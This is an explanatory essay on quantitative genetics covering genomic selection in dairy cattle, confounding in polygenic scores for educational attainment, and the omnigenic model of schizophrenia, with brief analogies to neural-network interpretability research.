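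Traits other than milk improved too. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* reports that improvement in dairy cattle sped up by 50 to 100 percent for most traits, and by more for some traits with low heritability. In US Holsteins, the yearly gain in fertility, lifespan and udder health rose three- to fourfold. When heritability is low, an animal's own record is a poor guide to its genes, so pooling the records of thousands of animals helps most with these traits.

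More recent figures come from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the US evaluations. Its geneticist Cole reported in 2025, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, that the rate of gain in Holstein bulls had almost doubled for protein yield and risen by about half for fat yield. The US database held more than 10 million genotypes, over nine million from females. Generation intervals were close to the biological minimum, so further acceleration will have to come mostly from the other terms of the equation.

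Gains elsewhere were smaller. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that annual genetic gain in French Holstein bulls rose by 33 percent after breeders adopted genomic selection, although the generation interval had halved. By the breeder's equation, the gain per generation must have fallen by about a third.

Most of these figures are predicted breeding values, so they could reflect errors in the scoring. But protein production per cow has also risen since 2009, and Cole attributes 67 percent of the increase to genetics and the rest to better management. Cole also cites a validation study in heifers which found that realised gains may exceed the predictions in some cases.

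Breeders can therefore change a complex trait quickly and in a chosen direction without knowing how the variants involved act. This works because they select whole animals, and a calf that inherits a favourable marker usually inherits the nearby causal variant too, whichever that is. Editing the marker alone would not change the trait unless the marker happened to be the cause. Such an edit is closer than selective breeding to ablating a network component because of its score.

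### Lower fertility as a side effect

Selection for one trait also changes any trait that is genetically correlated with it. If *r*₉ stands for the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility, and breeders select only on milk, then:

yearly change in fertility = *i* · *r* · *r*₉ · σ(fertility) ÷ *L*

With the genomic score from the example above and a correlation of −0.3, fertility would fall by 0.18 genetic standard deviations a year. Faster selection speeds up this decline in the same proportion as the intended gain.

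US Holsteins went through a decline of this kind long before genomic selection. Ma and colleagues report that between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Feed and housing also changed over those decades, but the University of Minnesota had kept one group of Holsteins unselected since 1964, alongside a group selected for milk, under the same management. Milk yield and fertility followed the national trend in the selected cows but did not change in the unselected ones, which is strong evidence that selection caused the decline.

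Ma and colleagues then compared the genomes and found that allele frequencies had shifted by at least 10 percentage points at about 40 percent of the 45,878 SNPs they examined. Selection had not driven any allele to fixation, the point at which an allele has replaced all other versions in the population. They identified 234 regions that selection had affected, and 125 of these contained or lay near genes with known roles in fertility. In the regions with fertility genes, marker effects on milk and on pregnancy rate were more strongly opposed than in the genome as a whole.

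The proposed explanation is hitchhiking, in which an allele that harms fertility becomes more common because it sits near one that raises milk yield. Alternatively, a single variant could affect both traits directly. The comparison doesn't clearly separate these possibilities. Also, 76 of the 198 fertility genes are known only for effects in males, so a fertility gene's presence in a region is weak evidence that it delayed conception in cows.

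Breeders could correct the decline in fertility without settling the question. The US began evaluating daughter pregnancy rate in 2003, and once fertility had its own score and a weight in net merit, breeders could select for it directly. For most of the preceding forty years, nobody had tracked fertility genetically, so breeding programmes could not protect it.

The correlations may also change. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of pigs under genomic selection in which the heritability of some traits halved and the genetic correlations between production and fertility became more extreme. It also notes that genomic selection has increased inbreeding in Holsteins, which could harm health and fertility and reduce long-term gains.

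### Why the effects need constant re-estimation

A marker is useful only while it stays correlated with a causal variant. When an animal produces eggs or sperm, recombination swaps segments between its paired chromosomes and can separate the marker from the variant. Selection also changes allele frequencies, and each new generation is less closely related to the reference animals. Cuyabano, Boichard and Gondro (2024), in *Expected values for the accuracy of predicted breeding values*, call the resulting loss an "erosion" of the SNP effects.

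In laying hens, genomic scores lost accuracy quickly. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* reports that scores for egg traits had an average accuracy of 0.43 in the first generation after the reference birds and 0.33 in the second. Adding the first generation's records to the reference data raised accuracy in the second to 0.49. Cole writes that continued recording has proved essential in dairy cattle, although many breeders asked when genomic selection was new whether they could save money by recording less.

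Scores that use the causal variants themselves should stay accurate for longer, because they don't depend on markers that recombination can separate from those variants. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* tested this in a simulation by adding causal variants to the markers. Adding variants that explained 5 percent of the genetic variance did not slow the decline in accuracy. Adding variants that explained 80 percent slowed it, but only in one of the four prediction methods. Partial knowledge of the causes may therefore help little in practice.

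The reference population must also resemble the animals that breeders want to score. *Genomic breeding value prediction and accuracy assessment for carcass traits* examined Jeju Black cattle, a Korean breed. Scores for carcass weight had an accuracy of 0.46 when the reference data came from Jeju Black cattle, but only 0.23 when the data came from Hanwoo, Korea's main beef breed. The usual formula did not predict this drop, since it gave an expected accuracy of about 0.5 in both cases. Scores for human height similarly lose accuracy when they are applied across ancestry groups.

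Even in a large and well-matched population, individual scores are unstable. Misztal and colleagues found that an animal's score can change by as much as one standard deviation between consecutive evaluations, and that a top-ranked bull can easily drop down the list. They recommend basing decisions on groups of animals. If the errors were independent, the average score of 25 bulls would have a fifth of the error of a single bull's score. The errors are partly shared, because all the scores use the same marker effects, so averaging reduces them by less. A breeder can accept some disappointing bulls as long as the herd improves, but a doctor using a polygenic score to advise one patient can't average out the error this way.

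### Untried combinations and new environments

In *Limits to Selection in U.S. Dairy Cattle After Several Generations*, Cole and Null (2026) used the marker effects to calculate how high a Holstein's net merit could go. The highest-scoring animal in their data had a net merit of $4,728. Combining the best existing version of each chromosome in one animal would give $11,705, and combining the best allele at each of 69,200 markers would give $39,903.

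No such animal has existed, and the calculation assumes that every effect keeps its size and adds to the others. Cole and Null warn that this may not hold near the limits. Such a cow might need more feed than she could eat, or be unable to keep her body temperature stable. Epistasis, in which the effect of one variant depends on another, is also a problem. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* simulated 50 generations and found that the rate of gain fell substantially as genetic variance and accuracy declined. Epistasis made the fall steeper, partly by making data from earlier generations less informative.

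A change of environment can have similar consequences. *Interfacing mechanistic and breeding scheme simulation to predict selection response* (Bouquet, Slagboom and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard statistical forecast with a mechanistic model of a cow. The model tracks how much energy a cow takes in and how she divides it among milk, growth, maintenance and body reserves. A cow that draws heavily on her reserves is less likely to conceive, and the simulated farmer culls cows that do not become pregnant.

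When breeders in the simulation selected for both fertility and efficient milk production, the statistical forecast was that cows would conceive slightly sooner, but in the mechanistic model they took longer. After 20 years of selection, the average number of lactations a cow completed fell from 5.9 to 3.8 with unlimited feed, and from 5.0 to 2.6 with restricted feed. With restricted feed, the strategy that improved efficiency least within a single lactation was the best for efficiency over a cow's whole life.

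The mechanistic model leaves out much of a real cow's biology, so its numbers are not forecasts for actual herds. Bouquet and colleagues estimated the inputs to the statistical forecast from cows simulated by that same model, but the forecast was still wrong because selection moved the cows into a range where the old correlations no longer held.

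## Years of schooling: what a polygenic score can mistake for a cause

Health surveys routinely ask how far people went in school, so geneticists can study educational attainment, usually measured in years of schooling, in very large samples. A polygenic score can predict a trait because its variants are correlated with family background, region or social class, even when they have no effect in the person who carries them. This problem matters much more for schooling than for height.

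### Three million people and 3,952 variants

*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 3,037,499 people of European ancestry and found 3,952 largely uncorrelated variants associated with years of schooling. Each copy of the median variant is associated with about 1.4 more weeks of schooling. A score based on SNPs across the genome explained 12.0 percent of the variance in schooling among Americans over 50 and 15.8 percent in a younger American sample. The previous study, with 1.1 million people, had reached 11 to 13 percent, so almost tripling the sample added little to the variance explained.

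In the younger sample, 7.3 percent of the people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 70.7 percent in the highest tenth. But schooling varied so widely at every score that Okbay and colleagues don't consider the score a meaningful predictor for any one person.

They then asked how much of the association comes from direct effects, the causal effects of a person's own alleles on that person. They measured how strongly the score predicted the trait, before and after accounting for the parents' scores, in about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with both parents genotyped.

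| Trait | Direct effect of the score ÷ its ordinary association | Share of the score's *R*² due to direct effects |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.96 | 92.5% |
| Height | 0.91 | 82.8% |
| Cognitive performance | 0.82 | 67.9% |
| Schooling | 0.56 | 30.9% |

The last column is the square of the middle one, because *R*² is the square of the correlation. A score that explains 13.3 percent of the variance has a correlation of 0.365 with schooling. Multiplying that correlation by 0.556 gives 0.203, whose square is 0.041, or 4.1 percent. If the ratio is the same in the American samples, direct effects account for about 4 of the 13 percentage points.

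An earlier analysis of Icelandic data found a higher direct share for schooling, 48.9 percent. But the contrast with height also appears in other work. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that the association between polygenic scores and British school-exam grades was 49 percent weaker within families than between them, while the association with height was only 12 percent weaker.

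### Where the rest of the association comes from

One source is population stratification, the confounding by ancestry that also affects studies of height. Suppose people in the north of a country get a year more schooling than people in the south because the north has more universities. Suppose also that an allele with no effect on schooling has a frequency of 51 percent in the north and 49 percent in the south. If researchers pool equal numbers from both regions, the allele will appear to add about a week (0.02 years) of schooling per copy. That is close to the median variant's 1.4 weeks, and in a sample of three million the allele would probably pass the GWAS threshold.

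Researchers can correct only for the ancestry differences that their data capture. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, 2024) found that substantial confounding can remain after the usual correction with principal components, perhaps because components based on common variants miss recent population structure. Coop and Przeworski (*Lottery, luck, or legacy*, 2022) note that local genetic differences within a country reflect centuries of history, and that many families stay in deprived areas for generations. Polygenic scores for schooling follow this local structure more closely than scores for most other traits.

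Parents' genes can also affect children through the home, which geneticists call an indirect genetic effect or genetic nurture. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* describes a hypothetical allele that makes parents read more books to their children. Suppose each copy in a parent adds two weeks to the child's schooling, while copies in the child have no effect on it. Children who carry the allele got it from a parent, so a GWAS would still associate each of their copies with two extra weeks of schooling.

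Researchers can look for such effects in the alleles that parents carry but did not pass on. According to *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology*, a score made from these alleles still predicted the child's schooling, and its association was about 30 percent as large as that of the alleles passed on. Parental investment is a plausible route. In *Genetic associations with parental investment from conception to wealth inheritance*, parents with higher polygenic scores for education tended to invest more in their children, mostly regardless of the children's own genes, and the parents' education accounted for much of the difference. But 30 percent is probably too high for parenting alone. According to *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, such estimates also include the effects of population stratification and of who has children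 with whom.

Assortative mating, mentioned earlier for height, creates correlations between variants on different chromosomes. If well-educated people tend to have children with each other, a child who inherits an allele that increases schooling from one parent is slightly more likely to inherit other such alleles from the other parent. Suppose an allele adds one week of schooling, and each copy of it comes with an average of 0.0002 extra copies of each of 1,000 other alleles that also add a week. The GWAS estimate of its effect would then be 1.2 weeks.

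Okbay and colleagues found that partners' polygenic scores for schooling correlated at 0.175. If couples had matched on schooling alone, the correlation should have been only 0.031. For height, the expected and observed correlations were close, at 0.087 and 0.106. Adjusting the schooling scores for schooling itself and for 40 principal components of ancestry lowered their correlation only to 0.091. Couples must also match on other things associated with the score, possibly personality, social class or where they lived when they met. Some of these are also sources of stratification, so the two explanations overlap.

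### Why siblings make a fair comparison

A parent with one copy of an allele passes it to each child with a probability of one half, whatever the family's income, region or reading habits. Which sibling gets the allele is therefore random, much like the assignment of patients in a drug trial. A family-based GWAS makes use of this by adding the parents' alleles to the regression:

schooling = constant + δ × (child's copies) + α × (father's copies + mother's copies) + residual

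Here δ is the direct effect, and α is the contribution of everything else associated with the parents' alleles. An ordinary GWAS leaves out the parents' alleles, so if people mate at random, it measures δ + α. In the book-reading example, δ is zero and α is two weeks.

When only siblings are available, researchers can compare the difference in their schooling with the difference in their alleles. Siblings usually grow up in the same region with the same parents, so the false effects in the first two examples disappear. The false part of the third disappears too. Chromosomes pass to a child independently, so the sibling who gets one helpful allele is no more likely to get the helpful alleles on other chromosomes.

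These designs still have limits. Because of linkage disequilibrium, an association identifies a region but rarely a particular variant. Siblings may also influence each other. Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings*, note that many family designs assume they don't, and extend two of these designs to measure such effects using Norwegian school records. Okbay and colleagues cite evidence that the effects are small. Imprecision is a more practical problem, because families with DNA data are scarce and alleles vary only about half as much within families as in the whole population.

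### Family-based results from 2025

In October 2025, Tan and colleagues published a revised version of their study of 34 traits in 17 cohorts. They increased their usable sample by inferring the alleles of missing parents from those of relatives. In the cohorts of European ancestry, common SNPs accounted for about 14 percent of the variance in schooling when estimated from ordinary associations, and about 7 percent when estimated from direct effects. The researchers attribute this drop mainly to assortative mating, because their heritability method already corrects for much of the stratification.

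Stratification is more prominent in the estimates for individual variants. Across the genome, 48 percent of the variance in the ordinary effect estimates for schooling was unrelated to direct effects, compared with 11 percent for height. Tan and colleagues think stratification is probably the main cause. Most variants have little or no direct effect on schooling, so even slight stratification can account for most of their estimated effect. The strongest associations are probably much less affected, and the study gives no reason to dismiss them as false positives.

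The confounding also creates apparent links between traits. The genetic correlation between schooling and body mass index was −0.29 when estimated from ordinary associations but only −0.07 when estimated from direct effects. Much of the larger correlation came from mating patterns and family circumstances, but a researcher who saw only that estimate might have looked for shared biology to explain it.

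Direct effects are not always weaker than ordinary associations. For cognitive performance, the two heritability estimates were almost identical, at 0.188 and 0.186, although an earlier sibling study had found a large gap. In a Chinese cohort, direct effects gave a higher heritability for schooling than ordinary associations did. Tan and colleagues suspect that the cause is biased recruitment or an environment that works against the genetic effects, and they want data from other East Asian cohorts before drawing general conclusions. *Genetic associations with educational fields* examined what people study rather than how long they study, and found no significant difference between direct effects and ordinary associations in 17,705 people. However, the scores explained so little in that sample that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

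### Different schools, countries and generations

Even a true direct effect may depend on circumstances. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, illustrates this with an imaginary variant that causes peanut allergy only in children whose families don't feed them nuts early. The variant's average effect is a tenth as large when one family in ten withholds nuts early on as when every family does, though the biology is the same.

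*Schools as Moderators of Genetic Associations with Life Course Attainments* followed people who had attended high school in Wisconsin in the 1950s. The study recruited graduates, so nearly all of them had at least 12 years of education, whatever their score. The score could therefore predict only what they did after high school. Whether students with high scores went on to college varied by school. The paper also cites research from Estonia, where a similar score predicted more of the variation in education after Soviet rule ended.

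Family circumstances also matter. *Comparison of Adopted and Nonadopted Individuals Reveals Gene–Environment Interplay for Education* reports that a polygenic score explained 7 percent of the variance in schooling among people raised by relatives, but only 4 percent among adoptees, whose home environment did not come from their biological parents. People in the lowest tenth of scores got significantly more schooling if they were adopted.

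Many researchers expect genes to generally matter more in rich families, where children have the resources to develop their abilities, while Gusev expects them to matter more in poor families, because rich children do well regardless. A score's accuracy also depends on ancestry. The score of Okbay and colleagues explained only 1.3 and 2.3 percent of the variance in two American samples of African ancestry, a bigger loss of predictive power than differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies can account for.

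### Red hair as a cause of poor schooling

In 1972, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that keeps red-haired children out of school. Variants for red hair would be associated with low attainment there, and a GWAS would list them among the "education genes". A family-based study would find the same association, since a red-haired child would get less schooling than a dark-haired sibling. Turkheimer (2019), in *Causation and Mechanism*, adds that even editing the hair genes would change how much schooling a child gets. The genes do cause low attainment, but through a rule the society could abolish.

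Some real cases come close. Turkheimer suggests skin colour, and Coop and Przeworski suggest left-handedness, which schools discriminated against for generations. Variants associated with left-handedness are linked to brain tissue, so a link to the brain doesn't exclude discrimination as part of the mechanism. This answers an argument by the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden, whose book *The Genetic Lottery* Coop and Przeworski were reviewing. Because the variants associated with schooling tend to lie near genes active in the brain, Harden infers that they act there and not through hair or skin.

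Coop and Przeworski add that the causes of differences between siblings may not explain differences between families. Siblings mostly grow up under the same rules, while people from different families may have had very different schools. A sibling study can show that a variant contributes to schooling, but not how much it contributes to inequality across a society.

### Weak explanation and its defenders

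Turkheimer calls results of this kind weak genetic explanation, because genetic differences correlate with differences in behaviour but nobody can say how one leads to the other. An allele with a correlation of 0.01 with IQ might help build a more efficient brain, affect how other people treat its carriers, as an allele for red hair could, or merely be common in a favoured group. It might also act through a long chain of events, like a recommendation letter that leads to a Nobel Prize thirty years later. Turkheimer suspects that every polygenic score for behaviour mixes all of these. Without a mechanism, he sees no basis for telling a particular student that their genes caused their low test results, or for choosing their curriculum accordingly.

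He reads the family-based results more harshly. In *Is Tan et al. The End of Social Science Genomics?*, he calculates that direct effects of common SNPs account for a median of 4.8 percent of the variance in the behavioural traits that Tan and colleagues studied. Scores built from those direct effects explained a median of 0.1 percent. He concludes that polygenic scores for complex behaviour don't work once researchers remove the confounding.

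Astral Codex Ten objects that readers mistook the 4.8 percent for the total heritability of behaviour, when it covers only common SNPs. The 0.1 percent is also a poor estimate of the direct effects, because the weights came from scarce family data and are very noisy. The schooling score of Okbay and colleagues, with weights from three million people, still has a small direct contribution of about 4 percent.

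In *We should measure effect sizes on substantively important scales*, the economist who blogs as wyclif argues that even a low *R*² can go with a large effect. In British data, 17 percent of people in the lowest tenth of a score with an *R*² of 0.04 went to university, compared with about half of those in the highest tenth. If half of this difference is causal, as both he and Turkheimer accept, moving from the bottom tenth to the top would raise a person's chance of attending by about 15 percentage points, which few parents would call trivial. But this compares the averages of two extreme groups, and it doesn't answer Turkheimer's objection to using a score to explain one student's results.

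How much the confounding matters depends on the use. Researchers testing a new curriculum can use scores to adjust for how well pupils would have done anyway. Turkheimer accepts this statistical use of scores, as do Coop and Przeworski. A doctor estimating heart-attack risk can also use any variant that predicts it. Parents choosing between embryos need direct effects, because embryos from the same couple are siblings. With the ratio that Okbay and colleagues found, the parents could expect only a little over half the difference in schooling that the ordinary association suggests.

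### The idealisations behind a score

The philosopher Davide Serpico approaches the same problem through idealisations, assumptions that scientists know to be false but adopt for a purpose. Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, identifies three in polygenic scores:

- Each variant adds a fixed amount to the trait.
- Genetic risk follows a bell curve.
- Single DNA letters are the right level at which to study genetic differences.

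Geneticists took these assumptions from older models built for other purposes. Serpico argues that whether an idealisation is legitimate depends on the aim, and that people now use scores both to predict disease and to choose treatments or changes in environment for individual patients. A false assumption may do little harm in predicting disease, but even an accurate prediction may not be enough to choose what to do for a patient. In Jencks's society, an additive score could predict schooling well without showing that the remedy is to let red-haired children into school.

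Okbay and colleagues tested part of the additivity assumption by looking for dominance, in which two copies of an allele have more or less than twice the effect of one. In about 2.6 million people, they found no variant with a significant dominance effect, and practically none from all common variants together. Adding the effects of the two copies therefore works well. A commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten objects that such tests rule out only simple departures from additivity. By analogy, code fully determines what a program does, but adding up the average effects of separate lines would explain little of its behaviour, and a slightly more complicated formula would hardly do better.

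### Breaking the correlates apart

The schooling example suggests a test for any statistical explanation, which is whether the association survives when researchers separate the supposed cause from whatever usually accompanies it. For genes, inheritance does the separating. The height score then keeps about nine tenths of its association, while the schooling score keeps a little over half. Red-hair variants in Jencks's society would keep all of theirs, so the test can confirm a cause without identifying the mechanism.

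Neural networks have no equivalent of this natural lottery. Researchers who train a probe to detect false statements from a model's activations, for example, must construct their own cases in which falsehood occurs without its usual correlates, or the correlates occur without falsehood.

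## Schizophrenia: the omnigenic model and its critics

In 2009, the geneticist David Goldstein questioned whether ever longer lists of variants would help explain a disease. Defenders of GWAS argued that even a weak association could lead researchers to an important gene. A common variant in *PPARG*, for example, only modestly affects the risk of type 2 diabetes, but the gene's protein is the target of a diabetes drug. Goldstein replied that this works only if the variants implicate a manageable number of genes. If explaining a disorder took a large part of the genome, the findings would implicate too many genes to give guidance about any of them.

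Schizophrenia comes close to the case he described. It is a highly heritable psychiatric disorder whose symptoms include hallucinations and disorganised thinking, and variants across the genome affect the risk of developing it. Boyle and colleagues used it as one of their main examples when they proposed the omnigenic model to explain why the genetic effects on a disease are so widespread.

### Where the heritability of schizophrenia lies

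Most researchers had expected risk variants to cluster in a few pathways, groups of genes that work together on one task. For schizophrenia, the obvious candidates were genes involved in synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. A 2014 GWAS found 108 associated regions, some of them near synaptic genes, but no functional category of genes appeared significantly more often than expected by chance.

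The weaker associations are even more dispersed. Boyle and colleagues cite an estimate that 71 to 100 percent of windows of a million DNA letters contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. The estimate is less informative about individual genes, because the genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes in 3,000 such windows, or nearly seven per window. If the genes that matter were scattered at random, about 70 percent of the windows would contain at least one even if only one gene in six mattered.

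Boyle and colleagues also estimated how much of the heritability lies in or near different groups of genes:

- Genes active in the brain contributed substantially, while genes specific to other tissues contributed little or nothing.
- SNPs near brain-specific genes contributed the most per SNP. But genes that are active in many tissues are so much more numerous that they contributed more in total.
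- A functional category's contribution was roughly proportional to its size. Genes for ion channels, which nerve cells need for signalling, contributed somewhat more than their number alone would predict. The largest contribution came from the largest category, protein binding, which has no special connection with schizophrenia.

Studies of rare variants, by contrast, can detect mutations with much larger effects, and they have consistently found an excess of these in synaptic genes and other genes with roles in nerve cells. Boyle and colleagues infer that the genes found through rare variants play a more direct part in schizophrenia than most of the genes found through common variants.

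Another possible explanation is that biologists have put many genes in the wrong categories, or don't know what they do. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, concede that the categories are imperfect. But they point out that laboratory screens, in which researchers disable genes one at a time, often find a much stronger excess of genes with relevant functions. Imperfect categories are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

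### Core genes, networks and peripheral genes

The omnigenic model explains the spread of the heritability as follows:

1. A modest number of core genes act directly on the disease.
2. Regulatory networks connect the genes in a cell so densely that any active gene is only a few steps away from a core gene.
3. A variant that changes the activity of some other gene, called a peripheral gene, therefore slightly changes the activity of core genes too, and with it the risk of disease.

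Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. Even if each core gene contributed 20 times as much variance as a peripheral gene, the peripheral genes would contribute five times as much in total.

The second step is the least certain. Boyle and colleagues based it on a finding from network theory that most real-world networks have short paths between almost any two points. But a short path between two genes doesn't guarantee that a change in one noticeably affects the other. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how weak effects spread through a cell's regulatory network.

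The model also predicts that a variant that regulates genes in a tissue will weakly affect every disease that depends on that tissue. Two brain disorders could therefore share thousands of variants without sharing any core genes. In its strongest form, the model implies that every regulatory variant active in the relevant cells has some effect on risk. This claim is hard to refute because a variant's effect could always be too small for a study to detect.

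Neural networks allow a similar distinction, although Boyle and colleagues don't discuss them. Some components contribute directly to a network's output, some affect it by changing what later components do, and many do both.

### *C4*, a gene with a known mechanism

Boyle and colleagues give the *C4* genes as an example of core genes for schizophrenia. These genes make an immune protein that marks material for removal. People differ in the number and types of copies they have, and in 2016 Sekar and colleagues showed that the forms that lead to more of one type, C4A, in the brain also carry a higher risk of schizophrenia. In mice, C4 helps mark synapses for removal as the brain matures, a process called synaptic pruning. The proposed mechanism is that too much C4A leads to too much pruning. The link between pruning and illness in people is still an inference, but few other common variants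 associated with schizophrenia have an explanation this detailed.

*C4* nevertheless explains very little of the heritability. For a disease that people either have or don't, geneticists assume an underlying scale of risk, called liability, and treat people above some threshold as ill. If a disease affects 1 percent of people, an allele with a frequency of 0.5 that raises the risk by 30 percent per copy would explain only about 0.5 percent of the variance in liability. The figure for *C4* must be lower, since 30 percent is roughly the difference in risk between its most and least harmful common forms, and many people carry forms in between.

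Researchers could study more genes the way they studied *C4*, but Liu and colleagues suspect that schizophrenia has a very large number of core genes, none with a large effect on its own. If so, a complete explanation would take a great many such studies, and these would still leave out the peripheral genes.

### Why distant variants can outweigh local ones

Liu and colleagues formalized the omnigenic model by treating a trait as a weighted sum of the expression of its core genes, where expression is the amount of RNA or protein a cell makes from a gene. Cis variants lie near the gene whose expression they affect and usually act on its regulatory DNA. Trans variants lie elsewhere in the genome and usually act through another gene whose product regulates the affected gene. A variant next to a peripheral gene can therefore be a cis variant for that gene and a trans variant for a core gene.

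In studies of people, mice, flies and yeast, trans variants accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the genetic variance in expression, and Liu and colleagues use 70 percent as a typical figure. Yet individual trans variants are hard to find. In blood samples from 913 people, only a handful had a statistically significant effect. If such weak variants account for most of the variance, a very large number of them must affect a typical gene. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* also reports that distant regulation accounted for most of the trait-related differences in gene expression.

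The genetic variance of the trait then has three parts:

genetic variance = Σγⱼ²*V*ⱼ(cis) + Σγⱼ²*V*ⱼ(trans) + Σ2γⱼγₖ*C*ⱼₖ

- γⱼ is the change in the trait for each unit of expression of core gene *j*.
- *V*ⱼ(cis) and *V*ⱼ(trans) are the variances in that gene's expression due to cis and trans variants.
- *C*ⱼₖ is the genetic covariance of core genes *j* and *k*, which measures how far variants raise or lower the expression of both together. The last sum runs over every pair of core genes.

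Unless two core genes are neighbours in the genome, their covariance must come from trans variants. This covariance can matter a great deal because pairs of genes far outnumber individual genes.

Suppose that a trait has 100 core genes, each with γ = 1. The genetic variance in each gene's expression is 1, of which 0.3 is cis and 0.7 is trans, and the trans parts of any two genes have a correlation of 0.1. The cis variances add up to 30 and the trans variances to 70. Each pair of genes has a covariance of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. There are 4,950 pairs and each counts twice, so the covariances add up to 4,950 × 2 × 0.07 = 693. The trait's total genetic variance is therefore 793, and the cis share is 30 ÷ 793, or about 4 percent.

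With the same assumptions, the cis share depends heavily on the number of core genes:

| Core genes | Cis variance | Trans variance | Covariance between genes | Cis share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 6.3 | 18% |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 693 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 69,930 | 0.4% |

The cis share falls because a person's cis variants raise the expression of some core genes and lower that of others, and their effects on the trait largely cancel out. But a trans variant that raises the expression of many core genes pushes the trait in one direction.

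This result depends on the direction of the effects. Pairs of core genes that rise and fall together but have opposite effects on the trait contribute negative terms. If the positive and negative terms balance, the last sum is zero and the cis share is 30 percent, however many core genes there are. In a study of blood that Liu and colleagues examined, the 10 percent of gene pairs with the most strongly correlated expression had an average genetic correlation of 0.12, so the 0.1 in the example is plausible for genes that work closely together. But across all pairs, positive and negative genetic correlations were about equally common. Liu and colleagues think that core genes probably tend to be regulated together, partly because groups of genes in the brain rise or fall together in psychiatric disorders. Nobody has measured this for the core genes of schizophrenia because there is no list of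 them yet.

The direction of effects matters for single variants as well. If a trans variant affects 100 core genes, and each change shifts the trait by 0.01 units in a random direction, the total shift will typically be about 0.1 units. If all the shifts go the same way, the total is 1 unit. Liu and colleagues call a gene that affects many core genes in a coordinated way a peripheral master regulator. Their examples include *KLF14*, where a variant associated with type 2 diabetes influences the expression of 385 other genes in fat tissue. A strong GWAS association therefore doesn't show that a gene acts directly on the disease.

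### Natural selection against large effects

Evolution could also explain why so many variants have small effects. People with schizophrenia have fewer children on average, so natural selection tends to remove alleles that greatly increase the risk or keep them rare. As with height, an allele contributes 2*p*(1−*p*)β² to the variance. At the same frequency, an allele with ten times the effect of another would contribute a hundred times as much variance. But if the weaker allele has a frequency of 50 percent and selection holds the stronger one at 0.25 percent, they contribute almost the same amount.

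O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, think that relatively few genes have critical effects on most traits, and that selection has hidden this by limiting how much any one variant can contribute, an effect they call flattening. Such a limit would arise if selection against a variant grew with the square of its effect, as in a model by Simons and colleagues that they cite.

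They tested the idea using the effective number of associated SNPs, which measures how evenly the heritability is spread and gives little weight to SNPs with negligible effects. If four SNPs each account for a sixth of the heritability and 96 others share the remaining third, the effective number is about 9 instead of 100. Among common SNPs, it was about 14,000 for schizophrenia and 3,600 for height. Among SNPs with a frequency of 0.5 to 5 percent, it was only about 1,300 for schizophrenia and 800 for height.

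Across 15 traits, O'Connor and colleagues found that heritability was about four times as evenly spread among common SNPs as among less common SNPs, after adjusting for the number of SNPs in each group. Flattening predicts this difference, because selection has had less effect on the frequency of rarer alleles, many of which are recent. They knew of no other explanation for it.

The number of critical genes is much less clear. O'Connor and colleagues ran a simulation in which 5 percent of genes had effects ten times as large as the rest. Selection produced the observed fourfold difference between common and low-frequency SNPs, and heritability was spread about 30 times as evenly among common SNPs as among new mutations. When they added a few genes with far larger effects, the 30-fold difference rose to 600-fold, but the fourfold difference did not change. They estimate that more than 100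 genes have critical effects if the true difference is 30-fold, and far fewer if it is 600-fold. The data from common and low-frequency SNPs are compatible with both.

Networks and selection are compatible explanations, since networks could explain why so many genes have some effect and selection could explain why the most important ones don't stand out. But they lead to different expectations about the strongest GWAS associations. Boyle and colleagues expected these to help identify core genes, while O'Connor and colleagues warn that selection may have left only weak variants near the most important genes. O'Connor's group examined 37 regions associated with inflammatory bowel disease in which earlier work had narrowed down the causal variant. In 8 of these, the variant changed a protein, and none of the affected genes was under strong selection against damaging mutations. In the other 29,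 the variant lay outside the protein-coding sequence, and 12 of the nearby genes were under such selection. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a dramatic change to a gene can be common only if the gene is not very important.

This partly answers Goldstein. A list of associated variants may be a poor guide on its own, but O'Connor and colleagues suggest prioritizing genes under strong selection and those that studies of rare variants also implicate.

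### Disputes over the core

In 2018, Naomi Wray and colleagues argued that common diseases are more complex than the omnigenic model implies. They objected that the core is ill-defined, and that the causes of illness may vary more among people with the same diagnosis than the model allows. In *The Omnigenic Model* (2017), Boyle, Li and Pritchard had already replied to similar objections from other geneticists.

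They had deliberately left the definition of core genes open because they doubted that one definition would suit every trait. If a precise definition was necessary, they proposed the smallest set of genes such that, once their variants and expression are known, those of the peripheral genes do not help predict the trait. In 2019, Liu and colleagues defined a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly rather than by regulating another gene.

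The later definition is clearer, but it classifies some genes oddly. The gene *PCSK9* is an important drug target for lowering cholesterol, yet it counts as peripheral because its protein acts by breaking down another gene's product, the receptor that removes cholesterol particles from the blood. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and other borderline cases. A useful drug target therefore need not be a core gene, although finding drug targets is one of the main reasons to look for core genes.

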